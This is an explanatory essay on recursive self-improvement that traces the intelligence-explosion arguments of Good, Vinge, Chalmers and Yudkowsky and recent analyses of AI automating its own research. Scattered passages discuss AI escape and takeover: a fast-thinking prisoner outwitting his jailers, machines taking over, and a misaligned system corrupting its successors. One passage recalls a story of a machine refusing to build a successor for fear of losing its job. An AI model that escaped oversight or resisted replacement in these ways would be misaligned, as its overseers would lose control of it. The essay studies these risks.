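# Recursive self-improvement in AI safety: the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and why the idea long stayed theoretical

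## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or designs a better successor, and the improved system then makes further improvements. It matters to AI safety because it might take machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it faster than people could react. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the idea central to AI safety from the late 1990s. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, presented its best-known model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. All three wrote about machines that nobody at the time knew how to build.

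The process is a loop with four steps:

1. An AI system does AI research. It might write training code, run experiments or design chips.
2. The research yields a better AI system.
3. The better system takes over the research.
4. The cycle repeats, each time with a more capable researcher at the start of it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a sequence in which AI1 creates AI2, which creates AI3, and so on. The process is recursive because each AI takes over the research that produces the next. If an AI designed a superb chess program, the chain would end there, because a chess program cannot do research. For the chain to continue, each improvement has to increase the ability to do AI research or improve something that ability depends on, such as chip speed.

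AI could contribute to its own improvement in several ways. It might find better ways to design or manufacture chips. It might make training the next model cheaper or more effective. It might adjust its own weights, the numbers in which a neural network stores what it has learned, or improve its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and instructions. These loops vary widely in length. Ord estimates that designing a successor to the lithography machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades, while improving pretraining (the long first phase of a model's training) takes months and improving a scaffold takes seconds. The fastest loop is probably also among the weakest. Ord expects that a fixed model that kept redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements, because the model inside would stay the same.

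Parts of the loop have existed for years. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 others used it to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. People did nearly all the rest of the work. Whether such cases count as recursive self-improvement depends on which of several meanings of the term one uses.

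### Five ideas under one name

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that writers have used the phrase in several ways, often inconsistently. At least five things get run together:

- a technology that helps to improve itself
- a program that rewrites its own code
- an AI system that builds its successor
- the full automation of AI research
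- progress in AI that accelerates

Only acceleration is a claim about speed, and none of the other items on the list guarantees it.

Many technologies help to improve themselves. Blacksmiths forge their own hammers, and programmers write new compilers with the help of old ones. Cunningham and colleagues remark that, in this sense, "recursive self-improvement" would describe almost any technology in human history. This feedback is usually too weak to speed up progress by itself. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing research effort.

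A program can rewrite its own code without improving. Some computer viruses rewrite themselves each time they spread so that scanners will not recognise them, but the thousandth version is no more capable than the first. Self-rewriting also means something different for a modern language model than for the programs people imagined in the 1990s. The code that runs such a model is fairly short, and most of its abilities come from its weights, which no person wrote and which neither people nor models can yet read the way a programmer reads a program.

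When AI systems build their own successors, the pace of improvement depends on how much better each successor is and how long it takes to build. Suppose a system that scores 100 on some scale of ability builds one that scores 110, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. The next two systems score 115 and 117.5, and no system ever passes 120, even though each one designs its successor without any help. If each system instead added 10 points in a year, progress would be steady but would not accelerate. Progress accelerates only if the gains grow or the time between generations shrinks, and an AI's ability to build a better AI doesn't guarantee either.

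Fully automating AI research would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues define "automatability" as the point at which AI can autonomously make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. An AI lab that reached this point and replaced its staff one for one would get the same amount of research for the same money, so there would be no reason yet to expect faster progress. The lab might also keep its staff, because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly. Cheaper or better AI researchers would help, but they would still need chips for their experiments and might find each new idea harder to reach than the last. Cunningham and colleagues criticize Good on this point because he held that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

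AI progress can accelerate because companies buy more chips and hire more people. Companies have been doing both, and the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cunningham and colleagues propose testing whether AI systems are enough to make progress accelerate when such outside inputs stop growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their rough calculation suggests that it had not begun by September 2026. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, whereas Good meant a rapid, compounding rise that leaves human intelligence far behind.

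Acceleration does not require full automation. Recursive self-improvement could in principle speed up even if people kept choosing the research directions while AI did a growing share of the other work.

### Three definitions and three hard cases

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms used in this literature since 1965 and finds that most never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" is one of the few that did. Writers usually trace it to Yudkowsky around 2001, though Cunningham and colleagues call the origin unclear and say only that he plausibly coined it. They cite his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length study of how to design an AI that would treat people well. An early passage lists "recursive self-enhancement" among the reasons AIs might pass the human level very quickly.

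Yudkowsky had already described the process in *Re: AI*, a mailing-list message from November 1999 (Yudkowsky, 1999). He defined a "seed AI", his own term, as an AI that understands its source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. Such an AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became able to create nanotechnology.

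*When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system capable of designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The system must be able to do the whole job that an AI company does now, but it need not understand or edit its own workings.

Ord's August 2026 definition is deliberately broad. It covers cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where they do none. The system may edit its own files or build a new system, and the outcome may range from an intelligence explosion to gains that soon fizzle out.

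The three definitions differ in how they treat computers that help to design computer chips. Engineers have long used software running on older chips to lay out new ones. Yudkowsky's 1999 definition excludes this, because layout software has no understanding of its own code and because he treated hardware as a limit on the loop rather than part of it. Anthropic's excludes it because people run the project. Ord lists better chip designs among the loops that could feed an intelligence explosion, so for him the answer depends on whether the software counts as AI. A layout program from the 1990s probably does not, but a neural network that helps to design the chips on which its successor will train does, even if engineers make most of the decisions.

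A person who studies how to learn is harder to classify. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a wiki page on the forum where Yudkowsky published much of his work, describes the process as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements, which closely matches what this person does. Yet the page holds that human progress has not been recursive, because people pass on knowledge but their brains are the same as they were fifty thousand years ago. According to the page, without changes to the brain, new discoveries would eventually require more knowledge than anyone could acquire in a lifetime.

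These two positions are hard to reconcile, and the restriction to changes in the brain is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 1999. A student who takes up better study habits has not changed the brain that does the studying. Similarly, a language model can write itself better notes and instructions while its weights stay fixed. Ord would count this as recursive self-improvement and add that the gains might not last, but it would not meet Yudkowsky's standard or Anthropic's.

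Douglas Engelbart, who led the team that invented the computer mouse, had his engineers build tools to make their own work more effective. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, judged the effort "not recursive enough". The tools sped up the engineering, but not enough to produce further tools that would speed it up again. He compared Engelbart to an investor whose bonds pay so little interest that he can buy hardly any more with it. The test here is how much each round of improvement contributes to the next, rather than what a system can rewrite, as in the 1999 message.

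An AI company that writes its software with its own model is in Engelbart's position with much stronger tools. Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code it was merging as of May 2026, but said of recursive self-improvement in the same article, "We are not there yet". By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement had already started. Cunningham records that in June Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI can design its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI labs begins to compound. People could therefore agree on all the facts about Anthropic's engineering and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The strength of the feedback seems more useful to argue about than the label, since the speed of AI progress depends on that strength.

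### Takeoff, foom and superintelligence

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Recursive self-improvement is one possible cause. Writers call a takeoff "fast" or "hard" if it lasts between hours and months, and "slow" if it lasts years or decades. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff by this definition would involve much faster growth than in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson wrote about the subject and the world economy was taking about fifteen years to double.

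Hanson also debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and their debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), gave the field the word "foom". Foom is an informal name for a sudden takeoff inside one AI project. If thousands of firms improved their systems very quickly by trading with and learning from one another, that might be a fast takeoff, but it would not be foom because it would not happen inside a single project.

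Recursive self-improvement could eventually produce superintelligence, the usual name for an intelligence well beyond the best human minds. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that a superintelligence should be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Good's older term, "ultraintelligent machine", means a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Ord points out that a working self-improvement loop could stall much earlier, because of a lack of training data or some weakness in the system that started it.

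People worry about a fast loop largely because it would leave less time to respond to problems. If AI does more and more of the research into making AI capable, Ord argues, capabilities will probably outpace safety research, the developers' own deliberations and society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps from one model to the next would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much stronger ones arrived. A lead of a few months over a rival could become decisive. If AI systems build their successors, a single system with the wrong goals could also deliberately corrupt every system after it. Anthropic raises the possibility that, even without such intent, today's rare cases of misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developers want) could compound from model to model and become harder to understand. These dangers could arise even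 if growth were limited. If the loop only made AI research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would arrive every year.

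## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known version of Good's argument takes up three sentences of a paper he published in 1965. Science fiction writers had already described the idea. In John W. Campbell's 1935 story "The Machine", an alien race sets a thinking machine to build a better one, and it improves itself faster and faster. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside fiction.

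### From Turing to Vinge

Alan Turing warned of machines more intelligent than people in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio in May 1951. A thinking machine might think better than people do, he said, "and then where should we be?" He expected the species to feel "greatly humbled" even if people stayed in charge, for instance by cutting the power at crucial moments. He said pigs or rats could also supersede us, but he thought the danger from machines was much closer. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another radio talk from about that year, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he predicted that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers.

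Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave a reason why the gap might open quickly. In his own notes he traced the idea to a book review he published in 1951, but he spelled it out in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). This was a lecture at IBM, mostly about the brain and the perceptron, an early neural network that its inventor hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. On the last page, Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design an even better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines, and the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

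On the same page, Good made an early argument about the speed of takeoff. He suspected that an artificial brain would not be very useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many extremely good ones. He favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the loop more concretely. People would educate a machine, teach it how it is built, and then ask it to design a larger and far more economical one, which he guessed would happen in 1978.

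The famous passage appears in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Most of the rest covers how brains store and recall meaning, since Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to borrow from the brain's design. It would have a vast artificial neural network with many parts working at once, perhaps linked by tiny radio transmitters, and an ordinary computer for the more formal operations. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and would handle ordinary language well enough that it and its instructor could teach each other. Good thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century.

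He was less sure that it would be a good thing. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition when they quote the sentence. The condition is demanding because people would have to rely on the machine's cooperation before they knew how to control it.

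Good later became more pessimistic about the outcome of an intelligence explosion, though this did not change his argument that one would happen. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, a book excerpt, James Barrat reports that Good's longtime assistant told him Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 autobiographical statement, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

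Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took the argument to a wider public. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's passage, including the condition, but thought that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". He argued that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also claimed that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter time scales, but he said only that he saw no reason why this would not happen and gave no positive reason to expect it. He acknowledged that the process might fail if hardware progress levelled off because nobody could automate increasingly complex design work. In his *Talk for Accelerating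 Change 2005*, he called the Singularity, his name for the event, "not at all a sure thing".

### The argument step by step

Good's three sentences compress at least six steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine is a far better designer of machines than any person.
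4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each improved machine can do the same in turn.
6. The improvements are large enough, and come quickly enough, to amount to an explosion.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to dispute, and the third follows from them. The fourth also requires that there be room for improvement. If there is, and people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer should be able to improve on their work. But some designs leave no such room. For example, even a brilliant designer can't write a program that plays noughts and crosses better than one that already plays perfectly.

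The largest gap in the argument comes after the fourth step. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to think that the improvements would stay as large from one machine to the next, and he did not say how long each would take.

His definition also starts the argument with a machine already far more intelligent than people. To argue that such a machine could be built, he relied on a guess about cost. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the money. In an article three years earlier, he had guessed that going from an artificial baby to an artificial baby Newton would add only a small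 percentage to the cost. He offered no evidence for either figure, and a footnote to the earlier article raises the possibility that brains above a certain size become impossible to organise, as some businesses do.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that critics could see which premise they had to deny. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. There are three premises:

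1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is something that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because the conclusion would then be almost trivial.

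For the first premise, Chalmers argued that evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He also thought that they would eventually be able to simulate a brain. The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but they cannot improve the method to produce a genius. A perfect simulation of a brain would have the same drawback. Engineers can usually improve a learning algorithm, however, and Chalmers expected AI to come from a method they could improve or to lead to one quickly.

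The third premise is Good's, and Chalmers filled the main gap in it with an assumption he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best system they can build scores 110. That system is 1.1 times as intelligent as its makers, so by the thesis the best system it can build scores at least 1.1 times 110, or 121. The next scores at least 133.1, and each later system is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the one before it.

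Chalmers considered how the thesis might fail. A 10 percent gain might lead to only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The two cases look alike at first and then separate completely:

| Generation | Each gain is 10 percent | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
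| 25 | 1,083 | 121.4 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

In the first case, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level at the 49th generation. In the second, it never exceeds the human level by more than about 21.4 percent, although every machine in the series designs a better one. Good's fourth and fifth steps hold in both cases. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

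Even the first column doesn't show how long each generation takes. If the first generation took a year and each later one took 10 percent longer than the last, the score would rise by a steady 10 points a year and take 990 years to reach a hundred times the human level. Chalmers therefore added the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the brain, so their steps will be quicker than ours. Ray Solomonoff had already worked out in 1985 how faster computers might speed up the design of still faster ones. Chalmers combined the two ideas in an extreme example. If every two years of a machine's own working time yields a successor twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into four years. He accepted that physical limits would stop the process well before infinity.

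Chalmers's main evidence for the proportionality thesis was a comparison between people. He argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is small on the scale of possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. A 10 percent gain in ability might therefore bring a gain of more than 10 percent in the next generation. The comparison suggests that small differences in talent can matter a great deal, but it cannot show whether later problems would be harder, because Turing and his contemporaries faced the same problems with the same knowledge. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) calls the growth assumptions behind such arguments scientifically implausible. A philosophy journal published 26 responses to Chalmers's article, and in his 2012 reply he expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated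 on the thesis.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

The scores in the table treat intelligence as a single measurable quantity, like height. Many psychologists believe that people have a general intelligence, because those who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others. Critics think this general factor is a statistical artefact. Even if it is real, a machine that does well at one kind of task might not do well at others. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, a critic of the idea of a singularity, set this difficulty aside in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) and assumed that intelligence can be measured and compared.

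Chalmers answered by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He argued that it needs only some ability that increases the power to create systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate, because a better programmer might write a program that programs better still. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they go along with programming, as scientific ability might but wisdom or happiness might not. The link can also be indirect, because a system can build another system that has a talent it lacks.

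The restated argument still holds despite the objection, but its conclusion is narrower than Good's. It implies runaway growth in whatever ability drives self-improvement, but leaves open how much other abilities would grow. For example, a machine could far exceed people at writing AI software and still be a poor judge of character.

A separate problem is that the result depends on the choice of scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first column of the table runs from 2 to about 4 instead of from 100 to 10,672, and each percentage gain is smaller than the one before. Chalmers conceded that for almost any measure on which his argument succeeds there is another on which it fails, and he asked only for a measure that fits our intuitions about intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) shows that a change of scale can also create an apparent explosion. If a chess program's skill, I,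 climbs steadily towards 1, the level of perfect play, then the same skill measured as 1/(1 − I) grows to infinity, even though the last improvements are tiny.

Chess also shows how improvement could reach a ceiling. A perfect strategy exists, though no computer could feasibly calculate it, and no player could improve on it. Hutter and a colleague had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formal measure runs from 0 to 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the top score. Intelligence on this measure can't grow without limit, but a tiny advantage near the top might still decide which agent wins a competition. Hutter doubted that people are already close to the top, though he could not rule it out.

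Chalmers thought it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had stopped just short of the limit of intelligence. Good had suggested in 1962 that it might have stopped where it did because a person with a much larger head would be top-heavy. Machines have no such constraint, and Good considered it "odds on" that their intelligence was not limited to the level of uninspired human work.

### Can a system design something more capable than itself?

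Turing and Good both answered the objection that a machine cannot contain more intelligence than its designer put in. In his BBC talk, Turing discussed Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century version of it, that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. He replied that people can give orders without knowing where they will lead, just as they can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates. In 1962, Good gave the example of a program that had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image, a neater proof than its programmers would have thought of.

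Evolution is stronger evidence, because it has no intelligence and still produced human minds. These cases refute the claim that a designer can never create anything more capable than itself. They do not show that people, or the machines they build, can create something with greater general intelligence than their own, or that they can do so repeatedly. Evolution had an enormous amount of time, and a program that beats its author at one task may be useless at designing programs.

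People might fall just short of the necessary ability, a possibility Chalmers called "failure of takeoff". He thought it unlikely, since people can already write programs and improve them. A series of small improvements might also lead to a design that no small change can improve, even though much better designs exist. Chalmers replied that there are a great many possible paths, and that a designer, unlike evolution, can jump to a distant design that looks promising. The reply is reasonable for the first few generations, but how far it holds after that depends on how easily each new designer can recognise a promising design, which nobody could test in 2010.

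### Speed without intelligence

Hutter asked what would explode if computers simply became faster. He considered a society of intelligent programs in a simulated world. If faster hardware speeds up the programs and their world equally, the inhabitants notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see the simulation run faster until they can no longer follow it, and it may look like random noise. Neither group observes an explosion of intelligence. If the extra computing power instead adds inhabitants, each one remains as limited as before, although the society as a whole may invent things faster.

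A program sped up relative to its surroundings gets more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with the same information. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of thinking at high speed would give a dog any human insight. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes a similar objection from Walsh, that no increase in speed would let a dog beat a decent human at chess.

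The dog example shows that speed and intelligence are different things, and Chalmers treats them as independent from the start, but it is a less convincing guide to what fast machines could do. A dog does no AI research at any speed, whereas a human-level researcher running a thousand times faster might do a great deal, at least where the work did not have to wait for experiments. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and had little doubt that the prisoner would escape. Chalmers therefore expected a modest gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, to have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

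### Defeaters

Chalmers thought the argument was most likely to fail because machines able to build better machines might still not do so. A war or a technological accident could end the research, or energy and money could run out, as resources do in most natural feedback loops. But he expected known energy sources to last for many generations of AI+.

People might also decide not to build such machines, or might prevent others from building them. When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. The machines might also refuse to design their successors. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine would not design a better one for fear of losing its job, and he suggested letting such a machine improve itself gradually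 by adding new equipment. Chalmers noted that a single AI+ that strongly wanted to create successors might be enough to start the process, but only if it came first, since other AI+ systems might otherwise be able to restrain it.

Chalmers acknowledged that the line between a defeater and a failure of the proportionality thesis is blurry, and a shortage of resources could count as either. If machines can design better successors but lack the chips to build them, the shortage could be a defeater that leaves the thesis intact, or it could mean that the machines never had the capacity to create those successors, which would make the thesis false. Progress would stop either way, so anyone using the argument to predict an explosion has to estimate the supply of chips as well as the intelligence of the designers.

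## How Yudkowsky's seed AI went from a goal to a danger

Yudkowsky's earliest argument for runaway progress, like Solomonoff's in 1985, was about faster computers. In his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity", AIs improve the computers they run on. The first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Chalmers later used the same series. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes a version of the essay that puts the end of the series in 2021.

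By November 1996 Yudkowsky was telling a mailing list that computer power would go to infinity four years after computers could do research as well as people. Eugene Leitl replied that memory speeds were hardly rising and that progress would come in jumps, with a long wait for nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) once chipmakers reached the limits of printing circuits with light. He added that software used up much of the extra power. An older home computer of his had started in about a second, but his current one had to load many programs before he could begin work.

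The argument also leaves out the time it takes to manufacture chips. An engineer who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the factory. In a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky quoted his old argument and called it "horrifyingly naive". He kept only the idea behind it, that the future contains a feedback loop that the past did not.

### From faster chips to better code

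By 1998 Yudkowsky had moved the loop from hardware to software. The philosopher Max More was sure that people would build human-level AI but doubted that it would jump straight to superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Singularity Analysis* with a model of three quantities: power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the AI's computing hardware, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets out of that hardware. A more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency, and higher efficiency on the same hardware makes it more intelligent again.

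Whether the loop keeps going depends on the size of each gain. If extra intelligence makes the AI hardly any more efficient, it is stuck at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If each gain in intelligence leads to another at least as large, the AI has passed the "Transcend Point". He expected the main bottleneck to be architecture, the overall design of the system, because an AI must understand its own architecture to design new abilities rather than only tune the parts it already has. He thought EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, had got stuck at this point because it could not program itself for new subjects. He predicted that an AI that got past this bottleneck would make "a sharp snap upwards", starting below the human level and quickly passing it.

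Yudkowsky conceded that More's doubt had some force. People are all about equally intelligent, which could mean that minds in general tend to get stuck near the human level. He replied that genes and automatic growth processes wire human brains, not the people themselves. The similarity between people therefore shows at most where those processes stop. This reply removes one reason to expect a halt at the human level, but it gives no positive reason to expect a sudden jump past it. Yudkowsky called his claim that architecture was the last bottleneck "just a guess".

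Yudkowsky was already using the term "seed AI" in 1998. He defined it in a message of November 1999, where he also claimed to have invented it. He was answering Rob Harris, who had dismissed talk of a seed AI becoming an enemy of humanity. Yudkowsky agreed, writing that he was "certainly" not worrying about it and that the whole point of a seed AI was to attain intelligence beyond the human level. The message gives two end points for the self-improvement loop, hardware limits and nanotechnology. Nanotechnology would presumably remove the hardware limits, since an AI could use it to build itself more hardware.

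### The design of a seed AI

Yudkowsky described the design in "General Intelligence and Seed AI" (2001) and developed the theory behind it in a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He divided a mind into five levels, from bottom to top: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. He held that no single principle explains intelligence and that a mind is a system of specialised parts that depend on one another. He blamed the failures of earlier AI research on "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple process behind intelligence.

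Yudkowsky thought a seed AI would need all its parts from the start, in primitive form, making it a "complete but imbecilic mind" that its programmers would then improve. Evolution had built very complex animal brains first and reached general intelligence only at the end, because every change had to be useful as soon as it appeared. A human designer, by contrast, can plan ahead and change several parts at once. Once the AI had any general intelligence, it would use it to help build the rest, and it could gradually take over from its programmers.

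Nobody built an AI to this plan. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written in or before 2002 "completely obsolete" on his website, and said he no longer thought the five-level theory was useful for building an AI from scratch. But the advantages he expected a machine mind to have over a brain do not depend on the five levels, and he and others continued to rely on those advantages in their arguments.

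One advantage of a seed AI was that it would be able to read its own code. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *The Plan to Singularity* that human programmers have no built-in sense for code, so they work like a person without a visual cortex drawing a picture pixel by pixel. He wanted to give the AI a "codic cortex" that would perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes. The AI could then watch large parts of a program run, spot the errors and fix them. Since the AI is itself a program, any gain in programming skill would make it better at improving itself. This works only if the AI's abilities are in code that a programmer could follow, and most of a language model's abilities are not.

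The second advantage was that an AI can add hardware. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and evolution stopped enlarging it when the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. An AI's owners, or the AI itself, could obtain more computers. Yudkowsky thought that even an inefficient start might help. If the first crude seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a brain to think at all, and then rewrote itself to be as efficient as a brain, its old abilities would take up 1 percent of the hardware and the rest would be free for new ones. A seed AI that started out efficient, on a tenth of a brain's computing power and with no hardware to spare, might instead stay at the human level for years, though he guessed ten at most.

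An AI's speed would shorten every round of self-improvement. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the processors of the time ran hundreds of millions of cycles a second. If an AI needed about as many steps as a person, it could do in minutes a chain of reasoning that takes a person weeks. It could also combine this speed with human-style judgement. Yudkowsky imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, so that he could check a million moves in a fraction of a second while wondering where to put his queen.

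A human scientist takes decades to educate, but a developer could add researchers by copying a trained AI for the price of the hardware to run it. The copies could test different improvements at once and share whatever worked. Yudkowsky expected more from enlarging one mind than from adding others, and he remarked in a late 2008 post that nobody would substitute four chimpanzees for one human.

### The forecast of 2005 to 2020

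In 2001 Yudkowsky guessed that his team's seed AI would reach self-sustaining self-improvement, or "go critical", between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Some of these dates began as deadlines in *The Plan to Singularity*, where he had set a target of 2010, or preferably 2005, because he feared that nanotechnological weapons might wipe out humanity first. He wrote that the target was not the most likely date.

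He explained why his dates had moved earlier in a mailing-list message of 17 January 2001. A reader, Jim Fehlinger, had noticed that Yudkowsky's date for the Singularity had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008, and asked why. Yudkowsky replied that the range still went up to 2020 and gave several reasons for the change:

- He had once pictured the whole human race pooling its computers to build a seed AI. He now believed that he had worked out how to build one himself on a cluster of ordinary machines.
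- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand. The brain needs so many neurons working at once, he argued, mainly because each is so slow, and a fast processor could do the same work in sequence.
- Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI somewhat faster.
- He had started to ask by what date he would need to act if he wanted to act before the Singularity.

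The last of these is a reason to prepare early, but it isn't evidence about when a seed AI will arrive. The first was Yudkowsky's belief about his own unfinished design, and it was wrong, since neither his team nor anyone else had built a seed AI by the end of 2020. The failed forecast is evidence that he misjudged how hard the first step was, but it doesn't test what would happen after that step, because nobody had taken it.

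### How the goal became a danger

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The organisation, now called MIRI, wrote in 2024 that its original goal had been to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because it assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* said that if governments tried to regulate AI research, its supporters should oppose the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China.

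*Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, made safety a design problem. A "Friendly" AI benefits people and does not harm them once it can make plans in the real world. Yudkowsky required that this hold however intelligent the AI became, so he ruled out any safeguard that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. Such a safeguard might work well at first but would later "fail utterly". He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Both the harm from failure and the benefit of success could be arbitrarily large.

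Yudkowsky was still optimistic. Sceptics had imagined an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. Yudkowsky answered that everyone who hears the story can tell the AI has behaved badly. He argued that if programmers could give an AI a full understanding of the judgement people use to see this, they might not have to trade safety against usefulness. His chapter on policy marks regulation and the abandonment of AI research with minus signs.

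The larger change came in late 2002. Yudkowsky's September 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes how he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised that they would have been disastrous if anyone had managed to carry them out. He had acknowledged the need for Friendly AI in 2001 but had not really believed the project could fail. He had also argued that delay was dangerous because less careful projects would succeed first. He now adopted the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

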